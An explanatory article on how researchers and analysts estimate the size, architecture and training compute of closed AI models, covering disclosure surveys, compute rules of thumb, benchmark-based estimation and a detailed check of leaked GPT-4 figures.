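# How outsiders estimate the architecture, size and training compute of closed AI models

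## What developers withhold and what can be estimated from outside

A closed AI model runs on its developer's own computers, and the developer sells access to it. Customers send it text through a paid interface, the API, and get text back, but cannot download the model or inspect its internals. Most of the leading language models are closed, and their developers rarely publish how the models are built, how large they are or how much computation went into training them. Academics, research institutes, chip analysts and journalists try to work these facts out from leaks and from what they can observe from outside. People use the estimates to chart AI progress, to guess what a developer pays to serve its customers, and sometimes to argue about which models fall under laws that set a training-compute threshold.

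The best-known refusal to disclose came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a "Transformer-style model" (the Transformer is the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

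The GPT-4 technical report includes graphs of performance against training compute, but OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. The graphs show that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss (its error at predicting text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report doesn't give GPT-4's training compute in any absolute unit.

That same month, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used those graphs to estimate the model's size. It combined the plotted loss with a law published in 2020 on how loss falls as models grow, and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), roughly ten times the figure that leaked a few months later. The calculation treats loss on computer code, which OpenAI had plotted, as comparable to loss on ordinary language. Code is probably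 easier to predict, and if so, the low loss would make the model look bigger than it was.

### Disclosure in 2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, is the newest edition of the main transparency survey. It scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop comes from changes to the scoring, since 55 of the 100 items were new and the team made several others stricter. But companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to file a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

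The scores for compute and for basic facts about the model look like this for some of the companies:

| Company and model | Access | Compute items disclosed (of 9) | Model information items disclosed (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | closed | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | closed | 1 | 0 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | closed | 9 | 3 |
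| Meta, Llama 4 | open-weight | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 4 | 3 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | open-weight | 9 | 4 |

"Open-weight" means that anyone can download the parameters, so the size is public whether or not the developer cares to discuss it.

The single points in the table reflect even less disclosure than they suggest. Nine companies named their compute provider, and only nine scored any points on compute, so Google and xAI must have earned their single points for naming theirs. By the same reasoning, Anthropic earned its point for naming the models that Claude 4 derives from. None of the four gave a parameter count or a training compute figure.

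Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) adds a commercial motive for withholding size, which largely determines the computing and memory needed to serve a model. A published parameter count would therefore let outsiders check what the model costs to run. Writer doesn't fit these explanations well, since it sells a closed model and discloses every compute item. However, Writer and IBM report spending only about $7–8 million and $10 million respectively on their models, so I would not infer much about frontier developers from their openness.

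The survey covered flagship models as of May 2025, and later evidence is consistent with it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates the real growth, because the frontier developers have stopped reporting. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, lists eight new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all of them closed. Buyers do get practical information such as prices and maximum input length. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

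### A model small enough to count

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small model might have a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and represent each one as a list of 1,000 numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model looks up each token's list in a table of 30,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The 30 million numbers in that table are parameters because training sets their values.

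Ten layers then process the lists in turn. Each layer has an attention block of 4 million parameters, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by eight sub-networks, or "experts", of 8 million parameters each. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means that a small routing step in each layer sends each token through only two of the eight experts. In a dense model, every token would pass through the whole network.

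The model therefore has two parameter counts. Its total is 30 million for the table plus ten layers of 68 million, or 710 million. Its active parameters, those used for any single token, are 30 million plus ten layers of 20 million, or 230 million. (The routing step adds only a few thousand parameters per layer, few enough to ignore.) The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines the arithmetic per token. A headline figure for the size of an MoE model that isn't labeled as total or active could be off by a factor of three here, and by more in models with many experts.

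At the end, the model multiplies the last list of 1,000 numbers by the same 30-million-number table to get 30,000 raw scores, called logits, one for every token that could come next. The software then converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. Customers of a closed model typically see only the resulting text, as Nikolić notes, though some APIs have given out more.

### Six operations per parameter per token

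Analysts measure training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each active parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how to correct it, which adds four more operations through two calculations, each about the same size as the first. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other finds how it depends on each layer's input, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. Training the imaginary model on 10 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 230 million × 10 billion, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹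 FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would give 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, calculates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40% more, based on that model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which hold 62 million parameters but are used by looking up a row rather than multiplying. Such tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in a very large model. The rule also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. These errors are minor compared with the others in this field.

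A bigger limitation is that the rule has three quantities, and an outsider may know only one. The same training compute could produce a model with many parameters trained on few tokens, or one with few parameters trained on many. The rule also leaves out total parameters, so even an exact compute figure would not reveal the full size of an MoE model. Compute figures usually cover only the training of the finished model, not the experiments that led up to it. IBM, one of the few companies to give a breakdown, told Wan and colleagues that the final pre-training run accounted for $2 million of its $10 million total.

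Outsiders can also estimate training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30–50%, so a wrong guess within that range changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

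Training compute can be estimated from a model's parameters and training tokens or from its hardware and training time, and comparing the two can expose implausible figures. An early guess put GPT-4 at 17 trillion parameters, with an estimated 28 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the usual rule for a dense model, training would take 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each ten times as fast as a V100 and running at 30% utilisation, would need almost two and a half years to do that. No AI developer had that many chips of that speed when OpenAI was training GPT-4.

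### The evidence, and how to judge it

Outsiders have roughly six kinds of evidence to work with:

- Leaks and press reports supply figures directly, from people who claim to have seen them.
- Chip counts, training times and power supplies lead to training compute through the multiplication above.
- Benchmark scores allow a comparison with models whose size or compute is public.
- Prices and output speeds bear mostly on active parameters, since every active parameter adds work for each token.
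- Logits, or probabilities derived from them, can reveal a model's width through linear algebra.
- Tests of memorised text and obscure facts bear on total parameters, because a larger model has more room to store them.

Several of these methods need open-weight models for calibration. An analyst measures models of known size, fits a curve and uses it to estimate the closed model's size. But the closed models that people most want to measure may lie beyond the calibrated range, because they can be more capable than any open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking of 1 September 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, in which closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four.

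Four tests apply to every estimate, whichever route it came by.

An estimate may be of a model's width, active parameters, total parameters or training compute, and converting one into another takes extra assumptions. It also matters whether the number is a best guess or a bound, because a lower bound of 500 billion parameters is consistent with a model that has 5 trillion.

Errors in these estimates are multiplicative, so fold error is the natural measure. An estimate that is off by 2x is either double or half the true value. Epoch AI grades its estimates "confident" (within 3x either way), "likely" (within 10x) or "speculative" (within 31x). Each range is meant to be a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. A speculative estimate of 1 trillion parameters would have a range of about 32 billion to 31 trillion. Epoch AI grades its compute figure for GPT-4 as speculative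 because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

Numbers in this field are often copied, so sources that agree may not be independent. Stanford HAI's compute charts use Epoch AI's data, and Wan and colleagues also use Epoch AI to identify the most compute-intensive models, so agreement among the three would count as one piece of evidence. Estimates can also make an analysis circular. If an analyst infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, that model cannot then serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores. Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude such entries from that kind of analysis.

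Developers occasionally release the weights of an older model or publish a figure, which lets outsiders check their earlier estimates. Otherwise, the closest substitute is to test the estimation method on open-weight models that were not used to calibrate it. This measures the method's error only for models of that kind, and a closed model may differ from them in its training data, its number of experts or the way its developer serves it.

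## Ada to Davinci: inferring size from benchmark scores

OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-3 than about GPT-4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported each size's scores on dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI then sold access to four GPT-3 models, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without saying how large each one was.

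In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, ran the four API models through some of the same benchmarks and looked for the published size with the closest scores. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge. The accuracies, in percent, came out like this:

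| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 51.6 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 54.3 | 52.1 | 43.6 | 70.2 |
| Babbage | 62.4 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 75.1 |
| Curie | 68.5 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Davinci | 74.8 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

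Gao concluded that the four models had about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. He called the evidence suggestive rather than ironclad, since his version of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably still fine-tuning the API models.

Gao also measured perplexity on LAMBADA, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct word, so there are 20 comparisons in all. In 18 of them, the size Gao chose has the closest score of the eight GPT-3 sizes. The exceptions are Babbage on PIQA and Curie on LAMBADA accuracy, which are both slightly closer to the 2.7-billion-parameter model. HellaSwag separates the sizes most clearly, because every API model scores within 1.1 points of its match and at least 2.4 points from any other size. Winogrande is nearly useless for identifying Ada, because the two smallest GPT-3 models score 52.0%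 and 52.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### One family of models

Gao's method worked because the API models almost certainly came from the family OpenAI had described, and within that family a benchmark score was a fairly reliable indicator of size. OpenAI trained all eight sizes on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web text, books and Wikipedia, and gave them the same basic design. Batch size and learning rate varied a little, but the main difference was the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had already found that a language model's loss depends strongly on its parameter count and only weakly on its shape, such as its depth or width.

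Shared flaws probably cancelled out too. Brown and colleagues reported that a bug had left some benchmark material in GPT-3's training data, and that retraining would have cost too much. Such a leak can make one developer's model look better than another's, but Ada and the published 350-million-parameter model presumably had the same leak, so it would have raised both scores.

Gao was also choosing from eight published sizes, which is much easier than estimating an unknown number. Neighbouring sizes mostly differ by a factor of two or three, so picking the wrong one would usually have been a modest error, but the two largest are 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If Davinci had been an unpublished model with 60 billion parameters, its scores would have fallen between those of the two largest models, and Gao would have had no published size to match them to.

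### Counting parameters from layers and width

Two of the matches can be checked with a formula from Kaplan and colleagues for standard dense Transformers:

**parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + embeddings**

The 12 comes from two parts of each layer. The attention block contributes four, because it has four tables of width × width numbers. The feed-forward network, which plays the role that experts play in an MoE model, contributes eight, because it has two tables of width × (4 × width) numbers. At a width of 1,000, those are the 4 million attention parameters and the 8 million parameters per expert in the previous section's imaginary model. The embeddings are mostly the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so they have roughly vocabulary size × width parameters. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a smaller table covers the 2,048 positions in its input.

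Brown and colleagues list 24 layers at width 1,024 for the 350-million-parameter model. The layers hold 12 × 24 × 1,024², or 302 million parameters, and the embeddings add about 54 million, for a total of 356 million. The model with 24 layers at width 2,048 has 1,208 million parameters in its layers and 107 million in its embeddings, which add up to the published 1.3 billion.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) later recovered widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage from the API. Each of those widths belongs to only one size in OpenAI's list, so the results confirmed Gao's match for both models.

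Width alone is much less informative about a model from an unknown family. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes models that reuse several of GPT-3's shapes with a larger vocabulary. With 24 layers at width 1,024, the multilingual model has 564 million parameters, compared with 350 million for the GPT-3 model of the same shape, and nearly all of the difference is in the embeddings. Two of the multilingual models have width 2,048, one with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters and the other with 48 layers and 2.9 billion. The formula would also badly undercount the parameters of an MoE model. It gives 12 million per layer for the imaginary model, which actually has 68 million per layer.

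### From scores to training compute

There was no published family of GPT-4o models in different sizes for anyone to match GPT-4o against. Epoch AI therefore compared models across developers, and estimated training compute instead of parameters. The first step is to collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near the score from guessing, rises, and flattens towards a ceiling. One common form is:

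**score = L + (U − L) / (1 + (M / C)^k)**

C is training compute, L the guessing score, U the ceiling, M the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and k the steepness. To estimate the compute of a closed model, the analyst puts in its score and solves for C:

**C = M × ((score − L) / (U − score))^(1/k)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 95%, M is 10²⁵ FLOP and k is 0.5. A model that scores 60% gets an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that scores 62% gets about 1.3 × 10²⁵. But going from 90% to 92% almost triples the estimate, from 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷. Scores near the ceiling are therefore a poor guide to compute, and so are scores near the guessing rate. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP struggle to beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

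Even on the steep part of the curve, estimating compute from a score magnifies errors. Denain found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. A five-point change in the score, perhaps from a different prompt, would therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of 2.6. Estimating size from loss magnifies errors even more. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, so a loss reading that is 16% too low makes the model look ten times too large. The 17-trillion-parameter estimate for GPT-4 came from working backwards in this way.

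Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks. This reduces the effect of one unusual score, but it can't remove a bias that all the estimates share.

In an analysis based on data from January 2025, Epoch AI used the method on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare how fast training compute grew inside and outside China. It kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most entries, and reported that including them did not noticeably change the comparison. In a later list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵.

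The GPT-4o figure happens to equal the known training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, but GPT-4o need not have 405 billion parameters. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use the same compute if trained on 63 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI tested the method by leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model of known compute, fitted the curves to the others, and estimated the removed model's compute. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family, which is a harder test because no closely related models remain.

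| Held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x too high |
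| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |

The average error is 2.2x, with a 90% interval from 1.1x to 5.0x. That is respectable for a method that needs only public scores, but the error figure comes from just seven estimates of six models, all of them open-weight.

The method is also too imprecise to determine which models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if that estimate is too high by the average error, the true value is below the threshold. GPT-4o would still be above the threshold if its estimate were too high by the average error, but not if it were five times too high.

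For GPT-4.5, the score-based estimate can be roughly compared with hardware evidence. Epoch AI's list puts the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so even the low ends of both ranges give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. The score-based figure looks too low, possibly because GPT-4.5 lay beyond the largest models in the cross-validation, where there was little data to constrain the curves.

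### New models on an old curve

The more predictable bias, however, is toward overestimating compute. Developers keep improving their data and training methods, so newer models need less compute to reach the same performance. Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls threefold each year, roughly the rate researchers estimated in 2024. A new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then match the scores of two-year-old models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst using a curve fitted to the old models would overstate the new model's compute ninefold.

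Dividing the answer by nine would fix this only if the rate of progress were well known. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. At sixfold a year, the correction after two years would be 36x instead of 9x. These rates are also averages for the whole field, and a leading closed developer may well have training methods that the makers of the calibration models lack.

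To address this problem, Epoch AI calibrated only on models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, because the model came out later than the others and its true compute was probably lower than the curves would suggest. The filter doesn't fully solve the problem. The largest error in cross-validation was for DeepSeek-V2, an MoE model whose scores were unusually good for its compute, which led to an estimate 4.6 times its actual training compute.

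Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, makes even the true figure for training compute ambiguous. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's figure should include the larger model's compute. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 10²⁵, an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for the small one is either five times too high or about half the combined total. An outsider can't tell from benchmark scores which comparison to make, and the developer may not disclose the distillation.

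Reinforcement learning adds to the error. After the main training run, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved as a sigmoid of the compute spent on this stage alone. Two models with identical pre-training can therefore get quite different scores, and a curve calibrated on pre-training compute would give a higher estimate for the one that scores better. Reasoning models also use extra compute on each answer, which is why Epoch AI didn't estimate o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores. This rules out the method for most leading models since late 2024.

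All these estimates share the circularity mentioned in the previous section. If a model's compute was estimated from the curve, the model will fall close to that curve on any later chart of scores against compute, even if the estimate is badly wrong.

Nobody can repeat Gao's experiment now, because OpenAI withdrew Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci on 4 January 2024. Epoch AI's score-based estimates are also dated, since most are for models released in 2024. Epoch AI's documentation still describes the method as an option when few details of a model's architecture, data and hardware are available.

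Epoch AI now uses benchmark scores mainly to measure capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a statistical method that puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that analysts can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). The index moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (Epoch AI, *Publications*). Epoch AI's work on compute that month started from chip shipments, data centres and company spending.

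## GPT-4: a leaked architecture and how far it can be checked

Within four months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a detailed description of its design was circulating online, including the number of layers. OpenAI had not published it, and the people who shared it did not explain how they knew.

The first reported parameter count came ten days after GPT-4's release, when the news site Semafor put it at 1 trillion. Thompson's (2023) web page *GPT-4*, which tracks news about the model, quotes Semafor as having spoken to "eight people familiar with the inside story". But the story was a history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and OpenAI, so it isn't clear how many of the eight knew anything about the parameter count.

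In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a different figure on the podcast Latent Space. He said he knew little about how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but did know "some rough numbers on the weights", though he named no source. According to Hotz, GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. He said that OpenAI "just train the same model eight times" and then use "some little trick", and that the system does "16 inferences", which he didn't explain. He thought OpenAI combined eight models because it could not make a single one larger than 220 billion parameters and had run out of gains from longer training.

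Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, replied on Twitter on 20 June that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treated this as a sign that the rumour was credible. His reply suggests that Hotz hadn't made the numbers up, but Chintala also wrote that information like this gets passed around, so he and Hotz could easily have heard it from the same person.

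The total of 1.76 trillion parameters, which spread quickly, is eight times 220 billion. It is right only if the eight parts share no parameters. In most MoE models the experts share the attention blocks, so this multiplication counts the shared parameters once for each expert. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, has about 45 billion parameters, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) notes, not the 56 billion its name suggests. If GPT-4 shared parameters in the same proportion, its total would be about 1.4 trillion.

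### Sixteen experts instead of eight

On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources" but described none of them. In the free part of the article, they put GPT-4 at more than 1 trillion parameters and argue that memory is too slow for a dense model of that size to generate text fast enough for its users. The detailed architecture is available only to paying subscribers.

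It did not stay there long. The next day a Twitter user, @Yampeleg, posted the details in a thread and later deleted it, but copies survived on Pastebin and elsewhere. Most people who cite the SemiAnalysis figures probably know them from such copies. The version that Thompson archived has these figures:

- GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters across 120 layers.
- It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token goes through two of them.
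- Another 55 billion or so parameters, for attention, serve every token.
- OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. It went through the text twice and the code four times.
- Training took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at 32% to 36% utilisation.
- That came to about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some claims in the thread are worded more confidently than others. Its author wrote "we believe" before the total parameter count and called the routing "allegedly quite simple", but labelled the mixture of experts "Confirmed" without saying who had confirmed it. The author later offered a theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand, and described it as "my own opinion". A reader of the copies can't always tell what came from SemiAnalysis and what @Yampeleg added.

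The Decoder reported that the new account confirmed most of what people like Hotz had already said. Both accounts describe a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, but Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion each, while the new account describes 16 of 111 billion. Both may be versions of the same information. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, and 16 experts make eight pairs, so someone who heard "16 experts, two at a time, 220 billion" could have turned it into eight models of 220 billion and misread the 16 as "16 inferences". There is no direct evidence that this happened. If it did, the matching totals come from one source and should count as one piece of evidence.

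Other sources certainly garbled the numbers when they repeated them. KDnuggets' *GPT-4 Details Leaked* (2023) presents the 120 layers and 1.8 trillion parameters and Hotz's eight models of 220 billion parameters as a single account. It also gives GPT-3 a trillion parameters instead of 175 billion. Thompson's one-line summary lists 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, directly above an archived thread that lists 16 of 111 billion. His table lists 1.76 trillion parameters and cites Semafor in a footnote, but Semafor had reported 1 trillion.

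The Decoder also lists two web datasets, CommonCrawl and RefinedWeb, among GPT-4's training data. RefinedWeb is a filtered version of CommonCrawl that came out in June 2023. By Thompson's dates, GPT-4 had finished training about ten months earlier, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that release. The archived thread says only that both datasets contain 5 trillion tokens. Its author may have meant this as a comparison, and The Decoder may have misread it as a list of training data.

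### Do the numbers add up?

Most of the leaked figures depend on one another, so outsiders can recalculate some of them from the rest. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second. The thread's assumed price for an A100 is $1 per hour.

| Quantity | Leaked figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion | 1.83 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion | 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion | 277 billion |
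| Training compute, from the model | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion | 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training compute, from the hardware | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 34% | 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tokens per expert in each batch | 7.5 million | 60 million × 2 / 16 | 7.5 million |
| Training cost | $63 million | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours × $1 | $57 million |

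Only the cost is noticeably off. A bill of $63 million would take 105 days, slightly more than the leaked range allows.

The two compute figures agree to within 1%, which at first sight looks like strong support for the leak. One is based on the size of the model and its training data, and the other on the chips used and the training time. The first section used the same comparison to reject the early guess of 17 trillion parameters.

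But the comparison would be an independent check only if someone had measured the utilisation, and the leaked range suggests that someone calculated it instead. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could do 6.07 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Dividing the 2.18 × 10²⁵ operations implied by the parameters and tokens by those two numbers gives 36% and 32%, the exact ends of the leaked range. Whoever compiled the account probably did this division and reported the result as the utilisation, in which case the hardware route was bound to agree. The figures still allow a weaker check, which is whether the implied utilisation falls within the normal range of 30–50%. It does, near the bottom, partly because frequent failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies, according to the thread.

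Different designs would pass the same checks. For example, a model with eight experts of 200 billion parameters, one expert per token and 80 billion shared parameters would have 280 billion active parameters and 1.68 trillion in total. It would need the same training compute as the leaked design, on the same chips and for the same number of days. The leaked account's coherence makes it less likely to be a careless invention or a badly garbled copy, but someone who knows the formulas could have produced an equally coherent guess. To tell a real specification from such a guess, outsiders would need one of the inputs from elsewhere, such as a chip count from a supplier with no connection to the leak.

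The layer count allows a finer check using the previous section's formula for standard Transformers, which gives each layer 4 × width² attention parameters and twice as many feed-forward parameters. The leaked counts of 55 billion and 111 billion are in almost exactly that proportion. With 120 layers, either count gives a width of about 10,700, compared with 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

The thread's claim that OpenAI used multi-query attention makes this less reassuring. That technique saves memory when the model is running, and it shrinks two of the four attention tables in each layer to almost nothing. At a width of 10,700, GPT-4 would then have about 28 billion attention parameters instead of 55 billion. The claims could still be consistent if, for instance, the model was wider and its experts were unusually narrow for that width. But someone may also have calculated the 55 billion from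 the textbook formula without allowing for multi-query attention. The headline numbers would change little, since active parameters would fall by only about 10%.

The thread's description of how OpenAI serves GPT-4 also contains an unresolved discrepancy. It describes clusters of 128 chips, in 16 groups of eight, but the model's 120 layers don't divide evenly among 16 groups, and the thread later fits them into 15. Its author noticed the problem and guessed that the first group might hold fewer layers.

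### A thousandfold slip

According to the thread, GPT-4 needs "~560 TFLOPs", or 560 trillion operations, to generate one token. This figure is a thousand times too high, because generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 280 billion active parameters need about 560 billion operations. The thread's figure for a dense model of the same total size, 3,700 TFLOP, is too high by the same factor, since 1.83 trillion parameters need about 3.7 trillion operations. Somebody apparently wrote "tera" instead of "giga" in both places.

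The training figures in the same thread show the mistake. If generating a token took 560 TFLOP, training on 13 trillion tokens, which takes three times as much compute per token, would need 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the leaked total. The error still spread widely. LMU Munich's web page *Leaked Details on GPT-4* repeats both wrong figures beside the parameter counts that disprove them.

The thread contains a second ambiguous unit: it puts the cost of running GPT-4 on 128 A100s at "$0.0049 cents" per 1,000 tokens, which could mean dollars or cents. At $1 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $128 an hour. If 1,000 tokens cost $0.0049, the cluster must process about 7,300 tokens per second, which takes roughly 10% of its peak computing speed. A cost of 0.0049 cents would require a hundred times as many tokens per second, or about ten times the cluster's peak speed, so the figure must be in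 dollars.

The two slips suggest that nobody checked the thread before thousands of people copied it, and that its more obscure numbers need recalculating before use. They are little evidence for or against the architecture it describes.

### Nvidia's 1.8 trillion

The closest thing to outside support came from Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI. According to Chiang's notes, *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, chief executive Jensen Huang said in his keynote at Nvidia's March 2024 conference that "the state-of-the-art OpenAI model" had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported this as GPT-4's parameter count. One of Huang's slides charted model sizes, with a model labelled "GPT-MoE" at the top with 1.8 trillion parameters.

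Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and former OpenAI intern, was more explicit. He wrote in a post quoted by Windows Report that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. For the 2,000 chips to do 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, each would have to sustain about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ per second. That is feasible, since the chip's peak is 20 × 10¹⁵ per second in its fastest and least precise number format.

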